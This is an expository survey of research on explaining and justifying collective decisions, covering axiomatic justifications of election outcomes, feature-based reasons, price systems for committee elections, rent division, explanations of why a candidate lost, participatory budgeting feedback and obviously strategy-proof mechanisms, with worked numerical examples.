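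Boixel and Endriss illustrate the definition with two ballots, one ranking the candidates a, b, c and the other b, a, c. Any nonempty set of the three candidates can win, so there are seven possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Pareto principle | Anonymity with neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | Possible | Ruled out |
| {b} | Possible | Ruled out |
| {c} | Ruled out | Possible |
| {a, b} | Possible | Possible |
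| {a, c} | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| {b, c} | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| {a, b, c} | Ruled out | Possible |

Both voters prefer a to c, so the Pareto principle rules out every outcome that includes c. That leaves {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Suppose a won alone. If a and b swapped places on both ballots, neutrality would make b the only winner. But the swap just gives each voter the other's ballot, so under anonymity a would still be the only winner, which is a contradiction. By the same argument b can't win alone, so the outcome must be {a, b}.

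All three axioms are necessary. Without the Pareto principle, c could win alone or share a three-way tie. Without anonymity, the voting rule could elect a alone by following voter 1, and without neutrality, it could do so by breaking the tie alphabetically.

By design, the argument doesn't mention the voting rule that the two voters used. Boixel and Endriss imagine a professional society that elects its president by a rule many members don't understand and some distrust. Its election committee publishes the anonymised ballots with a justification of the result. The committee could base this justification on the axioms that characterise the society's rule, or on others that it finds more convincing, as long as they support this result for these ballots.

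An outcome can therefore be justified even if the election that produced it was unfair. In Cailloux and Endriss's example with three voters, suppose that the first voter was a dictator and nobody looked at the other two ballots. The winner would still be a, and the argument from the three questions would still be correct. It would show that a deserved to win, but not that the society had treated its members equally.

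### How a computer finds the argument

A person can solve the example with two voters by hand. For larger ones, Boixel and Endriss use a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. The method is proof by contradiction:

1. List every profile that the voters could produce, including those in which some of them don't vote. Each profile gets a variable, whose value is the outcome for that profile.
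2. Write every instance of every acceptable axiom as a condition on these variables.
3. Add a condition that the outcome for the actual ballots is *not* the one to justify.
4. Ask the solver whether it can satisfy all the conditions at once. If it can, the axioms leave room for a different outcome, and there is no justification.
5. If it can't, find a minimal unsatisfiable subset. This is a group of conditions that contradict each other, but would stop doing so if any one of them were missing. The group has to include the condition from step 3.
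6. Take out that condition. The others are the instances in the justification, and the axioms they come from are its basis.
7. Check that some voting rule satisfies the whole basis. If none does, go back to step 5 and look for another subset.

In the example with two voters, step 3 adds the condition that the outcome is not {a, b}. This condition contradicts the instances of the Pareto principle, anonymity and neutrality used in the proof by hand.

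Justifications are hard to find because there are so many possible profiles. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, and each of n voters either submits one of them or abstains. If at least one person votes, there are (1 + m!)ⁿ − 1 possible profiles. That is 48 for two voters and three candidates, 342 with a third voter, and about 95 trillion for ten voters and four candidates. For three voters and three candidates, Boixel and Endriss's program needed 5 to 30 minutes to find all the minimal justifications of a given outcome, and it took longest when there were none.

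A better program can help only up to a point. Boixel and de Haan (2021), in *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions*, first consider the case where the axioms are already written out as a list of instances. Checking a proposed justification is then DP-complete. Problems in this class roughly combine a search for an example with a proof that no example of another kind exists. Here, the checker has to find a voting rule that satisfies the basis and show that no rule satisfying the instances gives a different outcome. Deciding whether any justification exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe to be harder still.

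If the axioms are given as general statements, which are much shorter than a full list of their instances, both problems are NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

These results concern the worst cases, and practical ones may be much easier. Nardi compares the problem to deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which is also intractable in theory. Yet modern programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of clauses. Nardi wanted an algorithm that could justify an outcome for about ten voters and three or four candidates within minutes. This would be enough for a research group choosing a doctoral student or a small committee voting on a new policy. A justification for a much larger election might be too long to read anyway.

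Nardi's algorithm generates axiom instances step by step instead of all in advance. It treats profiles as points and axiom instances as links between them. It starts from the actual ballots and generates the instances that apply to them, then those that apply to the profiles it has just reached, and so on, until the instances force the outcome. In the example with two voters, it visits only two of the 48 profiles, the original and the one where a and b have swapped places. The algorithm can also skip instances that follow from others, and use shortcut axioms that combine several steps into one. In tests on random and real data, it justified outcomes of moderately sized elections within minutes. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) published the algorithm in a paper with the same title as the thesis.

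A minimal set of instances doesn't include the order of the steps, so it still isn't an argument that a voter can follow. *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes* (Boixel, Endriss and de Haan, 2022) introduces a method that orders the steps using tableaux, proofs in which each branch follows one possibility until it leads to a contradiction. Each line pairs a profile with the outcomes still possible for it. For the two ballots, the first line has all seven outcomes, and the Pareto principle reduces them to three. The proof can then branch. On the branch where a wins alone, neutrality and anonymity lead to the contradiction, so the branch closes, and the branch for b closes too. The proof is complete when only the desired outcome is left for the actual ballots. There are usually many such proofs, and another program can find the shortest.

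Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions*, implement this approach in an online tool. Users enter the ballots and an outcome, and tick the axioms they would accept. The tool then shows the argument one step at a time, with a table of the outcomes that are still possible. If it doesn't find a justification, it may simply have reached its time limit or maximum search depth. Users can rate how convincing and how easy to understand each justification is. Endriss admits that researchers don't really know yet what makes a justification good.

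### Arguments about imaginary voters

Even a correct argument can be hard to believe. Cailloux and Endriss illustrate their algorithm for the Borda count with two voters, one who ranks four candidates a, b, d, c and another who ranks them c, b, a, d. Candidates a and b tie for first place with four points each, and the argument for this outcome has 16 steps.

The justification begins with an imaginary electorate of 14 people, made up of small groups for which the right outcome is hard to dispute. In some of these groups, for instance, every candidate appears once in each position, so all the candidates should tie. Reinforcement then makes a and b the winners among the 14. The next step adds four copies of the two real ballots and four copies of the same ballots reversed. These 16 ballots cancel each other out, so a and b also win in the combined electorate of 30. But the reversed ballots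 also cancel out the 14 imaginary voters. Removing those 22 ballots leaves four copies of the real ones, with a and b still the winners, and a single copy should have the same winners as four.

Each step is simple, but the two real voters may wonder why the argument needs an election with 30 ballots. Larger elections could have required even longer arguments, and for a while nobody knew how long they could get. In *Explainable Voting*, Peters, Procaccia and colleagues proved that O(m²) steps are always enough to justify a Borda outcome with m candidates, so the maximum number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of candidates, however many people vote. They also proved a lower bound on the length of such arguments, and according to Nardi this bound applies to a broad class of voting rules. The upper bound limits only the number of steps, so a single step can still refer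 to very many imaginary ballots.

Boixel and Endriss don't allow imaginary voters. They apply reinforcement only to groups of people who are actually voting, which they consider reasonable if the aim is to convince human readers. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c and a third ranks b, c, a. Under the Borda count, a and b tie with four points each. Because of this restriction, Boixel and Endriss's program can't derive the tie, even though, by a well-known theorem, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, cancellation, faithfulness and the unrestricted form of reinforcement. Imaginary voters would make the derivation possible, but they expect that few people would find the result intuitive.

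### Scoring the winner's advantages

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, offer a much quicker method that doesn't involve proofs. They take properties that theorists consider desirable in a winner, turn them into numbers, and tell voters where the winner did best. For elections in which voters rank the candidates, they use six features:

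- **First places.** The number of voters who rank the candidate first.
- **Bucklin score.** If nobody has more than half of the first places, second places count as well, then third places, until somebody passes half. The score is the candidate's total at that point.
- **Borda count.** The candidate's total points.
- **Head-to-head comparison.** How the candidate does against each rival in turn.
- **Last places.** The number of voters who rank the candidate last, where fewer is better.
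- **Greatest pairwise opposition.** The largest number of voters who prefer any one rival to the candidate, where fewer is again better.

The algorithm starts from a given winner, w. It discards every feature on which some other candidate does better than w. For each remaining feature it calculates

score = Σ |d(w) − d(t)| / D

Here d(w) is the winner's value, d(t) is the value of another candidate t, and D is the most extreme value a candidate could have. The sum runs over all candidates except the winner. Dividing by D makes features with different scales comparable. The algorithm then presents the features with the highest scores. Suryanarayana and colleagues show voters at most three features, to avoid overloading them.

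Suppose nine voters elect b from three candidates. Four voters rank the candidates a > b > c, three rank them b > c > a, and two rank them c > b > a. A candidate's head-to-head score is the number of rivals it beats in pairwise comparisons.

| Feature | a | b | c | Score if b wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 4 | 3 | 2 | Discarded |
| Bucklin score | 4 | 9 | 5 | (5 + 4) / 9 = 1.0 |
| Borda count | 8 | 12 | 7 | (4 + 5) / 18 = 0.5 |
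| Rivals beaten | 0 | 2 | 1 | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 |
| Last places | 5 | 0 | 4 | (5 + 4) / 9 = 1.0 |
| Greatest pairwise opposition | 5 | 4 | 7 | (1 + 3) / 9 = 0.44 |

The voters would learn that b beat both rivals head to head, that nobody put b last, and that b had the best Bucklin score. They wouldn't learn that b also had the highest Borda score.

Two of the three reasons are equivalent. With three candidates, a voter who doesn't rank b last must rank b first or second. Once second places count, b's Bucklin score is the number of voters minus the number who rank b last, so the two features always get the same score. Suryanarayana and colleagues noticed similar repetition in the reasons people wrote for them, where two of the three might be about first places. A designer could avoid this repetition by dropping any feature that can be calculated from one already on the list.

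The method takes little computation, since it only involves counting, and in an experiment its reasons made people more satisfied with outcomes they hadn't wanted. But a lead on some feature doesn't force the outcome the way a set of axiom instances does. It only counts in the winner's favour, and other candidates may lead on other features. If a had won the same election, the algorithm would have kept only first places, which score (1 + 2) / 9 = 0.33. Its explanation would then have been that a had the most first places, which is true. The algorithm would have failed to find a reason only if c had won, since c isn't the best on any feature.

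### Choosing the axioms to fit the winner

Someone who wants a particular candidate to win could exploit this by looking at the ballots, running the algorithm for that candidate, and publishing whatever reasons came out. Feature scoring makes this easy because it automatically discards the features on which the winner does badly. A notice announcing a's victory would omit that five of the nine voters ranked a last.

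Axiomatic justifications are harder to come by, but the same thing can happen with them. In an example from Boixel and colleagues, five sommeliers rank three Italian wines:

- Two rank Chianti first, Brunello second and Amarone third.
- One ranks Brunello, Amarone, Chianti.
- One ranks Brunello, Chianti, Amarone.
- One ranks Amarone, Chianti, Brunello.

Chianti beats each of the other wines by three votes to two, so under the Condorcet principle it is the only winner. But there is also a good argument that Chianti and Brunello should tie. One of the two sommeliers who put Chianti first and the one who ranks Brunello first, Chianti second and Amarone third form a pair just like the two voters in the earlier example, so for this pair Chianti and Brunello should tie. Among the other three sommeliers, each wine comes first once, second once and third once, so by symmetry all three wines should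 tie. By reinforcement, the five together should then choose Chianti and Brunello. A Chianti producer would no doubt prefer the first argument and a Brunello producer the second, and both could make their case without saying anything false.

Boixel and Endriss regard this flexibility as a strength. They describe colleagues who take occasional straw polls while working on a business strategy. After each poll, the group checks which proposals it could justify and how appealing the necessary axioms are, then continues the discussion. It helps the group to know that there are good arguments for two different proposals. It is much more questionable for the society's election committee, when defending a decision it has already taken, to pick the most convincing of several justifications and not mention the arguments for other candidates.

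In their own experiment, Boixel and Endriss tried all 216 profiles with three voters and three candidates, and never found justifications for two different outcomes of the same profile. In 204 profiles one candidate beat both others head to head, and the program found justifications only for electing that candidate. The other 12 were versions of Condorcet's cycle, where it found justifications only for a three-way tie. Conflicting justifications were impossible here because, in elections this small and without imaginary voters, there is a voting rule that satisfies all seven axioms, and anything that follows from some of the axioms must agree with that rule. With five sommeliers, the axioms can justify two different outcomes for the same profile.

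The best reply to the objection is that a group should settle its axioms before the vote, so that it can't search for different ones after seeing the ballots. Boixel and Endriss prove that a single normative basis can't justify two different outcomes for the same profile. By the nontriviality condition, some voting rule F satisfies the basis. If the basis justified both X and Y, F would have to produce both. But F produces only one outcome for any profile, so X and Y are the same. The result also holds for two bases if one contains the other.

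Agreeing on a list of acceptable axioms may not settle a decision, because the list can contain conflicting bases, as it does for the sommeliers. Boixel and Endriss suggest ranking the axioms as well. In their example, the staff of a new research centre can't agree on a voting rule, so they rank axioms by their appeal. For every decision, they look for the best set of axioms that justifies some outcome. They prefer the set whose lowest-ranked axiom ranks higher, and if the sets share the same lowest-ranked axiom, they compare the second-lowest. Chianti would have won if the sommeliers had ranked the Condorcet principle first, and there would have been a tie if they had ranked it last.

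The ranking of axioms in effect becomes a voting rule. Endriss gives the example of putting the Condorcet principle first, followed by the axioms that single out the Borda count. The result is Black's rule, which elects the candidate who beats all the others head to head, if there is one, and otherwise uses the Borda count. Members of a group that arrives at a rule this way may find it easier to say why they chose it.

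An early commitment can also turn out to be too weak. When Boixel and Endriss left out the Condorcet principle, the other six axioms justified a winner in only 168 of the 204 profiles. In the remaining 36, a committee that had agreed on those six could not justify a winner, and would be tempted to add a seventh axiom after seeing the ballots. To prevent this, the group needs a basis at the end of its ranking that yields an outcome for every possible profile. Even if they commit early, the members of a committee of five may have a good idea of how the others will vote, and can argue for the axioms that suit their own candidate. It would be better to choose the axioms before anybody knows who the candidates are.

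Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, examine what happens when people use axioms to make decisions and then to assess them. They separate norms about the outcome for given ballots, such as "the candidate with the most Borda points must win", from norms about the rule, such as "the group must use the Borda count". The difference matters for a group that follows Black's rule. In the election with nine voters, b would win because b beats both rivals, and b also has the most Borda points. This outcome should satisfy somebody who only wants the candidate with the most points to win, even though the group does not use the Borda count.

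But if the group told this person that it had used the Borda count, it would be misstating what it would have done with other ballots. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. It matters to someone who insists on the Borda count as a procedure, but not to someone who cares only about the outcome. The group can truthfully justify the decision by saying that b has the most Borda points, but it would be giving a false explanation if it said that b won because the group used the Borda count.

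The risk grows if a program writes a separate account for each voter, based on the norms that voter accepts. One voter might read that the group followed one rule, while another reads that it followed a different one. Voters who see only the ballots and the winner could notice this only by comparing their accounts or inspecting the rule. Boixel and Endriss also suggest publishing several justifications of the same result to convince more people. That is harmless as long as everybody can read all of them and none includes a claim about the procedure. The committee could also publish the strongest justification it can find for any other outcome.

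None of this determines which axioms a group should choose. Abramowitz and Mattei say they make no judgment about which axioms are good, and they leave open how to find out what norms people hold. Cailloux and Endriss suggest a more practical approach of testing an axiom on an example where it gives an uncomfortable result. They use the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn's argument against the Condorcet principle, which has 101 voters and nine candidates. One candidate, w, beats each of the others by at least 51 votes to 50, so the principle makes w the winner. But nobody ranks w first, 31 voters rank w sixth, and 19 rank w last. Another candidate, a, comes first on 50 ballots, third on 30 and fifth on the other 21. Many people who liked the principle in the abstract will feel that a should win. A group can argue about cases like this before it votes, when nobody knows which of its own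 candidates will be in the position of a or w.

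## Explaining a collective decision from the participants' preferences

A group that has agreed on its axioms may still find that several outcomes satisfy them all. For the three housemates, charging housemate 1 the whole $3 and charging everybody $1 are both envy-free. To see how the two divisions differ, they have to compare their gains. Each housemate's gain is the $3 at which they value their own room minus its price.

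| | Housemate 1 pays $3 | Everybody pays $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Housemate 1's gain | $0 | $2 |
| Housemate 2's gain | $3 | $2 |
| Housemate 3's gain | $3 | $2 |
| Smallest gain | $0 | $2 |
| Largest gain minus smallest | $3 | $0 |

The gains add up to $6 in both columns, because the rooms are worth $9 to the people in them and the rent is $3. Changing the prices only moves gains from one housemate to another. In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017) use this example to argue that envy-freeness is not enough. Their maximin rule picks the envy-free division in which the smallest gain is as large as possible. They prove that this also makes the gap between the largest and smallest gains as small as envy-freeness allows.

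A small gap doesn't guarantee a maximin division, though. Three Spliddit users had to divide a rent of $2,935. The maximin prices gave them gains of $414, $778 and $414, while another envy-free division gave them $656, $656 and $292. The gap is $364 in both, so comparing only the gaps gives no reason to prefer either.

The third user might also ask why their room can't be cheaper, when the second user gains so much more. The reported values show that the second user would gain exactly as much from the third user's room, at its price of $521, as from their own. If that room became cheaper, the second user would envy the third unless their own rent also fell. The first user, who also gains only $414, would have to pay for both reductions.

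Suryanarayana and colleagues classify the comparison of gains as an explanation and the appeal to envy-freeness as a justification. But the comparison explains the prices only if the rule chose them on that basis. Until April 2015, Spliddit used an algorithm that found an envy-free division without trying to raise the smallest gain. It then switched to maximin, so the same comparison could have been a false explanation before the switch and a true one after it. The comparison also relies on a norm, since somebody has to think that the smallest gain matters.

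Some housemates have other concerns, such as how much they can afford. Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025), in *Fair Rent Division*, let each person set a budget for each room. Their algorithms either find an envy-free division within the budgets or prove that none exists. Such a proof would explain why a housemate didn't get one.

An account of why one outcome occurred and not a named alternative is contrastive. Suryanarayana and colleagues describe several examples:

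- **Refugee placement.** The American agency HIAS uses software that proposes a community for each refugee family. Staff can override it, and the software shows them how the change would affect an employment score.
- **Scheduling.** A system for bringing staff back to the office during the COVID-19 pandemic explained why it had not met some of their preferences.
- **Sharing out tasks.** A participant proposes a different allocation, and the system shows that negotiating from that proposal would lead to a higher cost.

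Contrastive accounts are easy to manipulate, because almost any decision looks good compared with a bad enough alternative. Letting the participant name the alternative, as in the last example, is safer.

### Price systems for committees

A committee election has several winners, so its voters need to know more than who came first. In an approval election, each voter approves as many candidates as they like. Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, proposed an axiom called priceability, which asks whether the voters could have bought the winning committee with equal amounts of imaginary money. The purchases form a price system. As Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues, in *Market-Based Explanations of Collective Decisions*, set it out, the conditions are:

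- Each voter has a budget of 1 and pays only for candidates they approve.
- Each winner receives a total of p, the same price for all of them.
- Nobody pays for a losing candidate.
- The supporters of a losing candidate have at most p left between them.

Suppose four voters elect two candidates. Two voters approve a and a′, and the other two approve b. The committee {a, b} works at p = 2, because each pair of voters spends its whole budget on one winner. If the supporters of a′ complain, we can answer that they spent their money on a.

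The committee {a, a′} doesn't work at any price. The first two voters have 2 in total and must buy both winners, so p can be at most 1. The other two have bought nothing and still have 2 left, so p must be at least 2. Otherwise, they could buy b and have money left over.

But a price system can make a poor decision look fair. Suppose ten voters elect one candidate. Nine of them (voters 2 to 10) approve x and five (voters 1 to 5) approve y, but y wins. At p = 5, voters 1 to 5 spend their whole budgets on y. The other five keep theirs, so x's supporters have 5 left, which is no more than the price, and all the conditions hold.

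Peters and colleagues therefore consider priceability weak evidence of fairness. It limits how much money voters have left, but doesn't require them to have spent the rest wisely. Their stronger notion, stable priceability, also counts money that voters might wish to spend differently. Each supporter of a losing candidate counts for their unspent money or the most they paid for any one winner, whichever is larger, and these amounts must not add up to more than p. In the example, x's nine supporters count for 1 each, and their total of 9 exceeds the price of 5, so y's victory fails. If x had won at a price of 9, y's five supporters would have counted for only 5 in total, and the result would have passed.

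A computer can quickly check whether a committee meets this stronger condition. But in some elections no committee of the required size meets it, so a city couldn't promise its voters this kind of explanation in advance.

### Measuring each voter's influence

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, published in April 2026, fixes the price of a winner at 1 and lets the voters' budgets differ. Any committee then has a price system as long as every candidate has at least one supporter, even if an opaque algorithm or a single official chose the committee. A voter's budget measures their influence, their payments show which winners they used it on, and any money left over is unused influence. In a city that votes on public projects, for example, the residents of a district without a winning project could see whether they lacked influence or had used it on projects elsewhere.

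Many price systems can fit the same committee, so the paper proposes axioms for choosing among them. Three of these concern what it calls the faithful representation of influence:

- **1-stability.** Supporters of a losing candidate c must not have enough money to replace a winner w with c. For every such pair, add the unspent money of the voters who approve c but not w to what the voters who approve both paid for w. The total can be at most 1.
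- **Payments.** If a single winner doesn't have the most approvals, its supporters who also approve a most-approved candidate must pay less than those who don't.
- **Unspent money.** A voter whose budget is below the number of winners divided by the number of voters must have as much unspent money as 1-stability allows.

In the election with ten voters, suppose y's supporters pay 0.2 each. Voters 2 to 5, who approve both candidates, then pay 0.8 in total, so by 1-stability voters 6 to 10 can have at most 0.2 between them, or 0.04 each. The budgets now show that y's supporters had at least five times as much influence as voters 6 to 10. Under the payments axiom, voter 1 should pay more than each of voters 2 to 5, who would have been just as happy with x.

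A voter may have paid little because they got all the candidates they wanted, or because hardly anybody shares their taste. Under the third axiom, unspent money raises the voter's budget, so that a low budget is a sign of real underrepresentation.

A simple way to build a price system is Equal Split, which divides the price of each winner equally among its supporters. The paper shows how this can mislead. In its example, two voters approve three candidates, two others approve another three, and a fifth approves all six. The committee has two candidates from each set of three. Each winner has three supporters, so the fifth voter pays a third of the price of all four winners and has a budget of 4/3, while nobody else can have more than 7/6. This makes the fifth voter seem the most influential, although a voter who approves every candidate shouldn't affect who wins.

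The paper's preferred method, Continuous Phragmén, avoids this. Voters earn money at a steady rate and spend it as they earn it, starting with the winners that need the least from each supporter, within limits that preserve 1-stability. The method satisfies all the proposed axioms except monotonicity, which roughly means that a voter's relative budget shouldn't rise if they stop approving a winner. No method can satisfy all the axioms, because monotonicity is incompatible with three of the others.

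"Faithful" has an unusual meaning here. The axioms test whether the numbers make sense as measures of voters' influence, not whether that influence actually produced the committee. Continuous Phragmén would produce budgets and payments for every voter even if an official had picked the committee without looking at the ballots.

The paper separately tests the link to the real process by giving simulated voters hidden weights. A proportional voting rule used these weights to choose a committee, and each method then calculated the voters' budgets from only the ballots and the committee. The correlation between budgets and weights was above 0.7 in 65.3% of elections for Continuous Phragmén and 72.8% for Equal Split, compared with 37.3% for a baseline that makes budgets as equal as possible.

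This is impressive because the committee contains limited information about the weights. If two voters submit identical ballots, no method can determine which of them counted for more. But Equal Split did better than Continuous Phragmén despite violating two axioms that Continuous Phragmén satisfies, which casts some doubt on the axioms. A strong correlation across an election also doesn't guarantee that any particular voter's budget is right, so an auditor should treat a low budget as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfair treatment.

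### Why a candidate lost

In the earlier election with nine voters, b won although a had the most first places. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) offers a way to explain such a defeat to a's supporters. Suppose the group used the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who beats the most rivals head to head. The explanation needs only two results, b's and c's wins over a, each by five votes to four. Because a has no wins and b and c have at least one each, a would have lost whatever the result between b and c.

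Contet and colleagues call a candidate a necessary loser if the known results rule out a victory, whatever the missing results are. They look for the smallest set of results that rules it out. With eleven candidates there are 55 head-to-head comparisons, and candidates win five on average. A candidate who has lost six of their ten comparisons can win at most four, so another candidate must win more. Those six results are therefore enough to explain the defeat.

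Explaining why a candidate lost takes longer if its record is average or better, because the explanation must also show that some rivals did better. Under the Copeland rule, the explanation never needs more head-to-head results than there are candidates. Under the Borda count, the smallest explanation consists of individual voters' preferences between two candidates. In the example, the nine voters preferred a rival to candidate *a* ten times in total. This leaves *a* with 8 of the 27 points, below the average of 9, so again another candidate must have more.

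These accounts explain the result of a given rule without defending the rule. The group could truthfully tell a's supporters about the two defeats, but a would have won under a rule that elects the candidate with the most first places. An account that rests on the average also doesn't identify the winner, and some supporters may find it more convincing to hear that b beat everybody. Contet and colleagues use size as a stand-in for simplicity and leave the question of which accounts people prefer to later studies. They have fast algorithms to find the smallest account under four of the six rules they study, but only conjecture that fast ones exist for the other two, Borda and Copeland.

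### Advice for next time

Someone who is refused a loan can ask for a counterfactual that shows how to improve their chances. Suryanarayana and colleagues write that this "cannot be achieved" in mechanism design. Their claim is largely right about advice on which preferences to report, but too strong in general.

Under a strategy-proof rule, such advice can't help an honest participant. A losing bidder in a second-price auction could have won with a higher bid, but only by paying more than the object was worth to them. The advice can help participants who weren't honest, like the medical graduates who said they had submitted untruthful rankings. One of them might learn that an honest ranking would have led to a better job, and this wouldn't harm anyone's trust in the system.

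Under other rules, some advice may work, but it amounts to teaching people to lie. Maximin would charge three honest housemates $1 each. Housemate 1's earlier lie, a value of $1 for every room, also works against this rule. Spliddit's version, which avoids negative prices where it can, would then give housemate 1 the room for free and charge the other two the whole $3. The division would be envy-free according to the reports, and the smallest reported gain would be as large as possible.

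Gal and colleagues acknowledge that people can gain by misreporting, and that no envy-free rule for dividing rent can be strategy-proof. They doubt that this matters much in practice. Spliddit described its fairness guarantees but not its algorithm, so most users didn't know how it worked, and a user who wanted to gain by lying also had to guess accurately what the others would report. A counterfactual account would remove both obstacles. If all three housemates followed its advice, every room would cost $1 and their reports wouldn't show who wanted which. The rule might then give each of them a room they value at nothing, so everybody would lose $1 instead of gaining $2.

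The claim fails in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which city projects to fund. In *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) suggest that cities publish an "information package" for each losing project. In their example, ten voters have a budget of 10. The usual rule goes through the projects from most to fewest votes and funds each one that fits the remaining budget. A project that costs 7 and has six votes wins, which leaves too little for one that costs 4 and has four votes. The package for the losing project would say that it would have won if it had cost 3, or if it had received two or three more votes, depending on how the rule breaks ties. Its proposer can honestly try to lower the cost or win more votes.

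The advice is more complicated under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they approve. In each round, the largest group of supporters that can afford a project buys it. These payments are part of the rule, so describing them explains the result faithfully, unlike describing a price system constructed afterwards. The four voters can now buy their project. Another project, which costs 2 and has one supporter, would need two more votes from people who still have money. Votes from those four wouldn't help, because they have already spent theirs.

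The Polish town of Wieliczka used this method in 2023 to divide a million złoty among environmental projects. Boehmer and colleagues worked out what some of the packages could have contained. Project 21 cost 100,000 złoty and had 496 votes. It would have won with about 3% more votes or a price about 20% lower, so they suggest proposing it again with a slightly stronger campaign. Project 67 cost only 16,500 złoty and was about 15% short of the votes it needed, but its price would have had to fall by 70% because its supporters had spent nearly all their money on more popular projects.

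The proposer of Project 67 could also ask supporters not to approve anything else. Across 551 real elections, under a version of equal shares, Boehmer and colleagues found that 1,605 of 3,639 losing projects could have won if some or all of their supporters had approved nothing else. They think such information would help voters understand the rule and proposers plan their campaigns. But it encourages people to hide which other projects they like, just as the advice to housemate 1 does. A city could leave this information out and publish only how many more votes a project needed and how far its price would have had to fall.

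Honest advice may still fail the next time, when the projects and voters are different. Under equal shares, it can fail even with the same projects and voters, because a project that would win with a certain number of extra voters may lose with one more.

Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, consider causes of a project's defeat that are outside its proposer's control. They ask how many rival projects would have to be removed for a losing project to win, and which rivals hurt it most. The answers help to explain the defeat, but a proposer can rarely act on them. They mention an exception in which a group of activists who want a greener city could agree among themselves which projects to submit.

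## Interpreting how a mechanism works

The method of equal shares is a short list of instructions, so a voter in Wieliczka could read them to learn how it works. This is probably why Suryanarayana and colleagues found interpretation "completely absent" from explainable mechanism design in 2022. They attribute explainable AI's interest in interpretation to its black-box models, whereas a mechanism's rule is usually written down before anyone uses it.

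A few sentences later they call interpretation only "nearly absent", and one work in their table comes close to it. Lee and colleagues gave Spliddit users a breakdown of how the website reached its result and let them change the values to see what happened.

A written rule can also be hard to understand. The usual wording of the second-price auction rule, that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is complete and correct. With bids of $10, $7 and $4, the top bidder faces a price of $7 whatever they bid, and their bid only determines whether they buy at that price. Readers have to work out this consequence for themselves, and many participants in laboratory auctions don't.

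Suryanarayana and colleagues suggest that interpretation could help people choose better strategies. Economists were already working on this problem under other names.

### Making honesty obviously best

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) examines why some strategy-proof mechanisms are easier to understand than others. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, who wins at the current price. Dropping out at $10 has the same effect as submitting a sealed bid of $10 in a second-price auction, yet people make fewer mistakes in the clock auction.

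Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, judged from the moment when the two first differ. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

Suppose an object is worth $10 to a bidder. With sealed bids, an honest bid of $10 might lose and gain nothing, while a bid of $11 might win at a price of $4 and gain $6, so honesty is not obviously dominant. To see that honesty is still the best strategy, the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case and notice that a bid of $10 would also have won at a price of $4.

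In an ascending clock auction, bidders can find their best strategy without reasoning case by case. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10. When the clock shows $6, quitting gains nothing, and staying until $10 at worst also gains nothing. Above $10, staying can't gain anything and might lead to a loss. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person can recognise as best without case-by-case reasoning.

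Li shows in a second theorem that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are the ones an organiser can run by making only promises that each participant can check from what they personally observe. In a sealed-bid auction, a dishonest auctioneer could open a bid of $10 and invent a rival bid of $9.99, so honest bidding would no longer be safe. An auctioneer could also invent rivals in a clock auction, but wouldn't know when the real bidder planned to quit, and staying in until the price reached $10 would still be the bidder's best strategy. Publishing the rules of a sealed-bid auction is less useful if nobody can tell whether the auctioneer follows them.

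Li tested the theory at Ohio State University with 144 people in groups of four, who received no advice on strategy. Clock auctions were 31 percentage points more likely than sealed-bid auctions to end within $2 of the price that honest bidding would have produced. People also played for four money prizes whose values everybody could see. In some games they ranked the prizes on a list and a computer assigned the prizes in order of priority, while in others they took turns to pick one. In 36% of games with lists, the outcome differed from the one that honest choices would have produced, compared with 7% of games with turns.

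The auction result may not be due to obviousness alone, because the clock also showed bidders how many rivals were left. The prize result is harder to dismiss because it persisted in a separate single-round experiment with prizes worth up to $15, where the figures were 40% and 8%.

Changing the format in this way resembles Rudin's advice to build readable models, since the designer simplifies the system instead of describing a complicated one. Such a change isn't always possible. For example, top trading cycles is a strategy-proof rule for exchanging objects among people who each own one, but Li proves that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce the same results for three or more people.

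### Describing the same rule differently

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, keep the mechanism and change only its description. Their menu descriptions address one participant at a time and have two steps:

1. Use only the other participants' reports to work out which outcomes this participant could get. These are the participant's menu.
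2. Give the participant their favourite outcome from the menu, according to their own report.

In the auction with bids of $10, $7 and $4, the top bidder's menu has two options: buy the object for $7, or get nothing and pay nothing. Describing the auction this way makes it easy to explain why participants should be honest. A participant's report can't change their own menu, and an honest report gets them the best option on it.

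Every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description, because one can always run the rule on each report the participant might submit and list the results. Explaining a large mechanism this way would be hopeless, so the difficulty is finding a short menu description.

Median voting has a short menu description. Three people each vote for a number from 1 to 5, and the middle vote wins. Each voter's menu consists of the other two votes and any number between them, and the number on the menu closest to the voter's own vote wins. If the others vote for 2 and 5 and the voter's favourite is 3, voting for 3 elects 3, while an exaggerated vote for 1 elects 2.

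Gonczarowski and colleagues tested both kinds of description on 200 people online. In median voting, people voted for their best number in 70% of rounds with the usual description and 80% with the menu. The share who did so in all ten rounds doubled, from 26% to 52%. But 11 people dropped out while learning the menu version and five while learning the usual one, so these figures may leave out some people who would have struggled with the menu.

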